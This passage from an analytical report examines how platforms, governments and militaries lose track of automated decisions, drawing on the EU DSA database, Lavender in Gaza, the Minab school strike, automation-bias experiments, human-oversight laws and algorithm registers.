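| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported almost the same number of actions against ads in both places, about 49 million and 48 million, but labeled very different shares of them as automated.

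The comparison doesn't show which source is right, and it would not reveal an action missing from both. Platforms may also count actions differently for each source. X's report was much more detailed than its database entries, and the researchers think separate teams may be responsible for the two.

Much of the free text that could clear up some of this is boilerplate. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023. Google Shopping used one standard text for the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used another in 98.5%. Facebook cited the same section of its terms of service every time.

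In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) looked at 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is very small, and a language model coded it with Brandes checking, but the result agrees with the larger study.

### What the database has made possible

Researchers found these contradictions only because the database exists. Before 2023, an outsider who doubted a platform's transparency report had no list of individual decisions to compare it with. Now anyone can download the daily files, each of which stays available for 18 months, and the Commission offers a dashboard and free software for analyzing them.

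Other findings depend less on the disputed labels. Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million statements from the first four months and found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the EU and its neighbors in the European Economic Area. They also found that the more automated a decision was, the faster it tended to be. This result relies on the automation field, so errors in that field affect it. They conclude that the database, despite its shortcomings, lets more people help oversee platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to link the database's categories to platforms' terms, which might partly make up for the vague explanations.

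The database can also reveal misunderstandings. In 2023 Snapchat attributed several hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", organizations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content, but no authority had appointed any yet. Snapchat had probably confused them with its internal program of the same name.

The regulator has a similar opportunity. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 over matters that included content moderation. When two official submissions contradict each other, the Commission can ask the company about that specific discrepancy, even though the submissions alone do not explain it.

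### Who learns which decisions are automatic

The two automation fields give the public a rough idea, at best, of how much moderation is automated. TikTok labels most of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook labels none that way, but readers cannot conclude from this that a person looked at each post. The Commission could make the fields more informative by defining "partially automated" more precisely, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend in their 2026 study.

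Better labels would not have revealed the mistake with the cartoon. If it had happened in the EU, each removal would have produced its own statement, perhaps with a correct entry for automation and a reference to the policy on dangerous organizations. But the statements contain neither the image nor an identifier for the bank entry, so nobody could have seen that they all came from one mistake. They would not have included the 210 successful appeals either. The database lists single decisions, and readers can't group them by the system or rule that produced them. A public list of systems, by contrast, would not show the individual decisions each system made.

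The platform, by contrast, holds the images, the scores and the appeals, so it does not need the database to find out which decisions are automatic. But filing a statement does not require it to bring those records together. Meta had all the information about the cartoon and still left the image in the bank.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the database and the reports against platforms' internal data. A regulator could, for example, sample 1,000 Facebook decisions marked "partially automated" and ask for the internal log of each. The label alone does not establish whether a person took part in a decision, but the log could show whether someone opened the post before the restriction took effect. Such logs also have gaps.

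## Military targeting: Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab

An armed force can't undo a strike the way a platform can restore a wrongly removed post or an agency can repay a cancelled benefit, so it has to catch a targeting mistake before anyone fires. Armed forces now use software to suggest and rank targets, and they keep most of the records secret. Much of what outsiders know about Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, and about a US strike on a school in Iran, comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

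### Lavender's list of suspects

The main account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published on 3 April with its sister publication Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The magazine identifies them only by initials.

Lavender's formal purpose was to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. +972 Magazine reports that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and their homes.

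When software picks suspects by score, the length of the list depends on the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a program scores a million adults from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants. If 20,000 people score 90 or more and another 20,000 score from 80 to 89, lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list without any new intelligence about anyone. The added people resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them are probably civilians. Who sets the threshold, and why, can therefore affect both how many people are listed and how many of them are civilians.

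Lavender's list was also so long that even a modest error rate would affect many people. If one in ten of the 37,000 people on it were marked wrongly, 3,700 of them would not have been militants.

### Twenty seconds of review

Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, according to a passage of the investigation that Longreads (2024) republished. Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice. One officer said the human staff were often no more than a "rubber stamp" and reported usually spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

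At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly 17 twelve-hour shifts. The check would also catch only one kind of mistake. An officer would notice if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male teacher or shopkeeper with no link to Hamas.

The Israeli military replies that the system is an aid to analysts, not a target list. The military is describing what the software is for, while the officers are describing how they used it, so the two accounts conflict less directly than they may seem to. The Dutch grants officials who "merely pressed a button" also had a computer that officially only advised them. If the officers' account is right, people almost always accepted Lavender's marks, which makes the marks automated decisions in the sense used here. The rate at which people overrode the marks would be better evidence of this than one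 officer's estimate of the time spent per target.

Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the reports depend on anonymous intelligence officials. The Guardian also covered the story, but Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian's coverage is not fully independent confirmation. Six people with direct experience are much better evidence than one, but outsiders can't check the figure of 37,000 or whether 20 seconds was typical of the whole army.

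In 2021 an author using the name "Brigadier General Y.S." published *The Human-Machine Team*. Abraham confirmed that the author was commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, when the investigation appeared. The book, as quoted in a reprint by Progressive Hub, proposed a machine to relieve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. A senior officer had therefore publicly treated human approval as something that slowed the army down. This makes the officers' account more plausible, but it is not evidence of how the army used Lavender.

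### The strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. The school was on the same block as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that US military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war uses. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported the same conclusion, citing a US official.

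The number of deaths is still uncertain. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182 (The New Arab, 2026, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). But the UN human rights chief, Türk (2026), gave 168 as the reported total for pupils, teachers, staff and others, so the same number may have been used for two different groups.

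More detailed counts are a little lower. The newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

### What the Maven Smart System does

American officers planned strikes in this war with the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what the system could do by 2026:

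1. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It produces lists of targets of a given type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and ranks them by strategic importance.
3. For a chosen target, it suggests which unit should attack, with which weapons and from which direction.
4. A commander selects the strike by clicking on a screen.
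5. After the attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Maven had included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, since late 2024. Accounts of what Claude does there differ. The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may partly overlap, because a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. Klare reports that by May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from supplying the military because the company refused to work on autonomous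 weapons and domestic surveillance. Other companies were by then taking over its role.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

### How a school stayed in the target database

Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the grounds gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, sent US Central Command data on the building with a code that labeled it a military target. Central Command, which was running the war, used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

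One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, pointed out longstanding problems with it in 2020.

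The military looked at the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target (Kaine (2026)). The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from around 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least three years and the analyst had seen that the site had changed, so the age of the images would explain only part of the error. Someone in the military had interpreted the site correctly, but the correction stayed in one tool while the wrong entry remained in another, much as the Colombian cartoon stayed in Facebook's image bank despite 210 successful appeals.

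This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data based partly on old maps, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The agency's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were spread too thin, according to The New York Times. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

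### Warnings that did not stop the strike

CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's target-development platform had also displayed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date and needed rechecking. Its sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Cohen repeats this account in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and The New Arab adds that analysts could not update all the information in time. Neither identifies the platform as Maven.

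An alert of this kind is less useful than the analyst's note, because it shows that the data is old, not that the building is a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert, this one would not have stood out. The commanders could have removed every flagged target from the list until someone had checked it, but the alerts evidently did not force them to.

Lack of time is a weak excuse on the first day of a war planned by the attacker. In a letter to Hegseth and the head of Central Command, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) objected that the government had spent weeks preparing. The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the opening strikes of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone requested it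 before the strike on the school in Minab.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could have produced a much more specific warning about the building in Minab, but it would help little if commanders could bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the alerts about old data.

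### Review time per target

How much checking is realistic depends on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the time available. Suppose a command must check 1,000 targets in 24 hours and has 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift. The staffing figures are illustrative and do not come from the Pentagon. Together the reviewers have 240 working hours, or 14.4 minutes per target if they take no breaks. Different assumptions would change the result considerably.

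| Case, with 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts | Minutes of review per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 14.4 |
| The same, with two independent reviews of each target | 7.2 |
| 1,000 targets in 48 hours | 28.8 |
| 1,000 targets in three weeks | About 300 |
| 340 targets a day | About 42 |

The 48-hour case matters because, according to Albergotti, reviewers would normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The three-week case is closer to the time available before a planned opening attack.

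Fourteen minutes might have been enough to identify the school. Ali and Stewart found from archived copies that its website was still public evidence of a school beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings. A reviewer could have searched the internet in a few minutes but needed a reason to do so. Albergotti notes that reviewers who did not compare current satellite images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

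The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on how carefully people can check, but doesn't show how they use the time. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one officer could approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours. In Minab, several reviews over several years had failed to correct the entry, so time pressure on the opening day can't be the whole explanation.

### Did software choose the school?

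In March 2026, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how extensively the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for a congressional hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants, including AI's role.

The US military says that people approve strikes. Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to attack a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sift through data so that "our leaders can cut through the noise" and decide faster. This tells us who approved the strike on the school but not where the target came from, because a commander can also approve a target that software suggested. Researchers worry that automation bias could turn such approval into a formality.

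Albergotti makes the fullest case for human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is a fixed one. The compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. On this view, AI might even have prevented the strike, because it can search far more public information than a team of analysts can. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

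But much of Albergotti's account describes how the military usually picks such targets rather than what happened in this case. Klare gives a different version of Central Command's preliminary assessment, in which the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, but still calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

"Human error" and "AI picked the target" may both be partly true. People could have entered the building in the database long ago, and Maven could then have drawn on that database when it ranked targets for the first day. In that case, people made the factual error, and the software influenced whether and how soon the building was attacked. It is equally possible that planners took the target straight from an old list and Maven made no difference.

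Outsiders could not tell these possibilities apart. Videos and satellite images helped them identify the weapon and the building, but an outdated database gives the same wrong coordinates whether a person or a program reads it. They would have needed to see when the building went on the list, whether Maven suggested or ranked it, which alerts appeared and who approved it. Public lists of government algorithms usually exempt military systems, and even an entry for Maven would not show what it had done with a particular building.

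### What people inside the military could find out

Within a week of the strike, military analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Investigators also looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, and less than two weeks after the strike officials were telling reporters that this was unlikely. The officials evidently had some basis for this view, but they have not made that basis public.

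Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigation had learned from its interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike and saw it as damage control.

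A US official disputed that, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. That reason for the delay is plausible, but it also implies that the military could not readily trace one building from its first entry in the database to the order to strike it.

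Some basic facts about the procedure are still missing. Kaine asked in July how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and what review follows. No published account establishes whether the platform recorded who bypassed the alerts, or what Maven did with this target. If those records exist, investigators could probably settle the argument over software quickly; otherwise they have to rely on what officers remember.

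The military also seems to know little about the results of its strikes. Cooper told a Senate committee in May that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties "from the 13,629 munitions", according to The Intercept (2026). The same article reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The low number of investigations could mean either that few civilians died or that the military had too few staff to investigate.

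### The withheld report and the UN's findings

The officer in charge of the US investigation submitted a report in April 2026. The 25 senators asked for the full report and an unclassified public version by 20 July. A Senate defense bill would block much of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over this and other overdue reports (WOKV). In October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand protested against a reported plan, which the Pentagon had not confirmed, to keep the findings from the public until after the November elections (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). The Pentagon appears not to have published the findings by early December. Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

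On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strikes on the school and on a sports facility elsewhere in Iran, and that both were war crimes (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The second strike suggests that Cooper's single investigation was not enough. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit it by accident. This conclusion is compatible with the outdated database entry, since US forces could have aimed at the school while wrongly believing it was military.

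Whether a strike is a war crime also depends partly on what commanders knew. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and according to Human Rights Watch, a serious violation is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. The mission's investigators concluded that US forces had acted recklessly (Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026)). If commanders did bypass alerts about old data, that would be stronger evidence of recklessness than failing to act on a note they never saw.

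Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its conclusion convincing. The mission was at a disadvantage, however, because Washington answered none of its three letters, according to Shalev.

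## How the organizations lost track, and how they found out

Every organization in these cases knew it had the software, but it usually lacked an accurate account of the rule, the authority behind it or the results.

| Case | What software did | Who supposedly decided | What the organization could not answer | How long | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA and its clients | Scored loan applicants | The lender | By what rule, since each firm had only part of it | At least five years | An applicant, through the courts |
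| Wells Fargo | Worked out who qualified for mortgage help | The bank, by its approved rule | By what rule in practice, and with what results | Eight years | The bank's own review |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Selected applications for checks | Officials | By what rule, since the department wrongly denied using nationality | Almost two years until it corrected its answer | The data protection authority, after a tip |
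| Michigan unemployment benefit | Made fraud findings and began collection | The agency, sometimes through examiners | With what results, and sometimes whether software had decided | Almost four years until the reviews ended | Claimants who appealed, state auditors, then the agency |
| Australian job seekers' payments | Cancelled payments after a third failure | Software, under a law that supposedly allowed it | On whose authority | 17 months until a warning, 27 until the pause | Outside lawyers advising on something else |
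| Facebook's police cartoon | Removed copies of a banked image | The reviewers who banked it | With what results | Unknown | The Oversight Board |
| Lavender | Marked people as potential targets | Intelligence officers | By what rule, according to some of those officers | At least several weeks | Journalists, from officers |
| The school in Minab | Unclear, but may have ranked the target | A commander | By what rule an outdated entry became a target | Over six years after an analyst noticed the change | The analyst, then investigators after the strike |

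Only Wells Fargo found its error through its own review. Facebook and the US military each had the information to correct a wrong entry but did not use it.

The table probably overstates how often outsiders discover the problem. A bank that finds a wrong input within a week has little reason to announce it, whereas lawsuits, audits and leaks produce public documents. Goldman Sachs and Amsterdam are missing from the table because they could answer most of the questions when asked.

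### Advice, old rules and suppliers

Officials can come to treat a system's advice as a decision out of habit, without anyone approving the change, as the Dutch student grants officers did. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that officials may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility.

An order can also turn a system's advice into a decision in practice. +972 Magazine's sources said that the Israeli army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If either account is right, commanders had more influence on the outcome than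 the officer at the screen. An order is more likely than a habit to leave a document that investigators can look for.

A rule can also stay the same while the law or the facts change. No error message appears when a parliament amends a statute or a navy gives up a building. How soon anyone notices may depend on who loses money. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, engineers at Google, reports that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code. The money was the firm's own, so the loss was hard to miss. The outdated Australian rule cost other people their income, and it ran for 17 months before anyone raised the problem.

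When a supplier calculates the score, as SCHUFA does, knowledge of the rule may be split between two firms. Outsourcing does not always have this effect. A contractor coded Michigan's fraud-detection system, but the agency still controlled the logic.

Software can also apply a single wrong entry or input to hundreds of cases, as it did with the attorneys' fees at Wells Fargo and the cartoon in Facebook's image bank.

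### Undeclared consumers

A model's output can also have users its builders don't know about. Sculley and colleagues call these users undeclared consumers. One team makes a model's predictions widely available, perhaps by writing them to a file or log, and another team feeds them into its own system without telling the first.

Suppose the hypothetical housing agency's data scientists save their risk scores to a shared file every night. The debt collection team finds the file and stops offering repayment by instalments to the 700 households that score 80 or more. A year later the data scientists recalibrate the model, which lowers every score by ten points, and they lower their own threshold from 85 to 75 so that the same claims stay on hold. The collection team still uses 80, which now corresponds to an old score of 90, so its list shrinks to 250 households. The other 450 can repay by instalments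 again, although nobody decided to treat them more leniently. If the scores had risen instead, more households would have lost the right to instalments, also without anyone deciding that they should.

The arrangement can distort the score. A household that has to repay everything at once is more likely to miss a payment, and if missed payments raise the score, the collection team's use of the score will raise it further. Sculley and colleagues warn of such hidden feedback loops. They think undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless the builders guard against them from the start, for example by restricting access to the output, because engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

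The paper draws on experience at Google and gives no figure for how often this happens. None of the cases in the table clearly involves an undeclared consumer. SCHUFA comes closest, since it knows who buys its scores but not necessarily what each buyer does with them.

Staff can also bring in tools their employer has not approved. *AI and Government Workers*, a Roosevelt Institute report (Shorey, 2025), compares two surveys. In October 2023, mayors said only 2% of cities were using AI. In September 2024, more than half of senior-level government workers said they regularly used AI applications. Shorey interprets these figures as a sign of rapid adoption and possibly of a gap between official and ad hoc use. The surveys covered different groups almost a year apart, so they can't show how large any such gap was.

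### Why lost skills make it hard to go back

An organization that discovers one of these problems needs people who can do the work without the software, or at least judge whether the software is doing it properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explains why the organization may no longer have such people. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controls run the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong.

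Unused skills deteriorate, so an experienced operator who has only watched a screen for years may have become an inexperienced one. The next generation of operators is worse off, because they never did the work by hand. Yet an operator who has to take over needs more skill than routine work requires, because something unusual has probably happened. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

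Watching the system is also hard. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log may not help, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If an organization installed a computer because human judgment was not good enough, a person asked to judge its decisions has, in her words, an "impossible task".

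Cuts in staff and skill would make each kind of loss harder to reverse:

- Where advice has hardened into a decision, officers who have not assessed a claim themselves for years have little basis for disagreeing with the computer.
- An outdated rule is harder to spot once the people who knew which law it came from have left.
- An agency that has lost its own specialists can't easily question a supplier, let alone replace it.
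- A wrong entry that affects many cases may need a manual review of all of them.
- Finding an undeclared consumer may require someone who remembers which teams asked for the data.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to offices. Officials usually have time to read the file on a benefit claim, whereas plant operators can't pause a chemical reaction to study it. Her point about speed applies better to military targeting, and her point about practice applies to both offices and targeting. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

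### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Experiments give mixed evidence that people generally defer to computers, a habit that would turn automated advice into decisions almost everywhere. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to assess teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

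The second study, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. It suggests that a human reviewer might correct an algorithm's errors about some groups but not others.

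A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, and it found no selective adherence either. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. All three studies compared algorithmic advisers with human ones, so they don't show whether people trust both too much.

Kahn and colleagues tested military judgment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

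In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were roughly 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one.

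Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training helped, but they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

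How much people defer to automated systems seems to depend heavily on the task and their reasons for doing it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, which suggests that an agency could increase deference just by requiring a form for every override.

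### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to make an algorithm safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that a person have the final say, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

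Green mainly objects that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Green reports that these overrides have raised detention rates and tended to be harsher on Black defendants. Explaining the algorithm may not help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

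Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to front-line staff with little power over it. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Green cites some evidence against his general pessimism. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many wrong scores. His demand for evidence seems better justified than his pessimism, because reviewers evidently do well in some settings and badly in others, and an agency has to find out how well its own reviewers do.

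### What an override rate can show

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement between people and software as a sign that the software is really deciding. The override rate alone can't settle that. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers never change a correct output, the override rate is *e* × *c*. Two agencies that each handle 10,000 cases could both have a rate of 1%:

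| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs (*e*) | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Share of errors caught (*c*) | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 900 |

To tell them apart, each agency could pick 500 cases at random and have experienced staff decide them without seeing the software's output. If these staff make no mistakes, they should disagree with the software in about 5 cases at agency A and 50 at agency B. Comparing their decisions with the final outcomes should reveal no remaining errors at A and about 45 at B. Chance would shift these numbers a little, but not enough to hide the difference between the agencies.

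This works only if there is a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that people may disagree about the correct outcome, for example about what is fair in hiring, which makes it hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software. Having two people decide each sampled case separately would at least show how often careful staff disagree.

Reviewers also change outputs that were correct. If *f* is the share of correct outputs they change, the override rate becomes *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors and change 5% of the correct outputs have an override rate of 13.5%. Reviewers who change 13.5% of all outputs at random have the same rate. In 10,000 cases, the careful reviewers fix 900 errors and create 450, while the random ones fix 135 and create 1,215.

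Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, also found an override rate of 13.5% at Sweden's public employment service, where an algorithm recommends whether job seekers should look for work on their own or join a support program. She studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The booking system assigned job seekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so she could compare caseworkers who overrode the algorithm often with those who rarely did.

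Overrides made the results worse on average. Job seekers whom caseworkers sent to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find work than those the algorithm would have chosen, and only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. More frequent overriding was also associated with lower employment overall. The algorithm was only modestly better than random guessing, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly compared with 57%. Rambjer thinks poor predictions alone are unlikely to explain the result, and that caseworkers were probably pursuing other goals as well.

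The agency's records made even the override rate difficult to calculate. They contained the algorithm's recommendation but no single field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it from later events such as the start of a program. The records of what happened after the decision were also incomplete. In a manual check, the agency found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or full-time studies that its registries had missed.

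### Did the organizations prefer not to know?

Hardened advice and outdated rules explain ignorance that nobody wants. The sociologist Linsey McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, argues that ignorance can also be an asset because it helps institutions deny liability after a crisis. Her definition of strategic ignorance includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information" (quoted in Van Portfliet and Fanchini, 2023, *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*).

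Evidence that someone set aside a warning, or stopped an inquiry that was likely to find something, would help show that an organization chose not to know. It would be stronger than evidence that the organization benefited from not knowing, which isn't enough because almost any organization accused of harm would benefit. Van Portfliet and Fanchini think researchers still lack a good method for studying such choices inside organizations.

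Robodebt fits the explanation best, because it went ahead despite warnings that it was unlawful. The Minab case may fit too, if commanders did bypass alerts about old data.

The Australian cancellations fit the description of wilful ignorance only in their last months, when the department already had draft legal advice and carried on. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) treats wilful ignorance as a process that develops over time instead of a single choice between knowing and ignoring. That describes this case better than either "knowing" or "ignoring" does.

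Wells Fargo is a poor example of an organization losing track of its automated decisions, because it widened its own review and published a higher count of the people it had harmed. The Facebook cartoon case is also a poor example, because Meta had built an alert for this kind of error and failed to act on it. SCHUFA's trade secrets and Meta's refusal to publish error rates are examples of secrecy, which keeps outsiders ignorant rather than the organization itself. If the Dutch department's wrong answer about nationality was an evasion, someone there knew the truth.

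Not knowing how an algorithm makes decisions also may not protect an organization much from blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. They assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when it came from outside. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has some reason to buy its software, even though using a supplier can make it harder for the agency to know what rule the software applies.

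## Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a published list of the algorithms an organization or government uses, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in September 2020, each with a handful of systems. Amsterdam's list included software that scans the number plates of parked cars, and Helsinki's consisted largely of chatbots and library software. The cities described each system's data, workings, human oversight and risks, and invited comments from residents.

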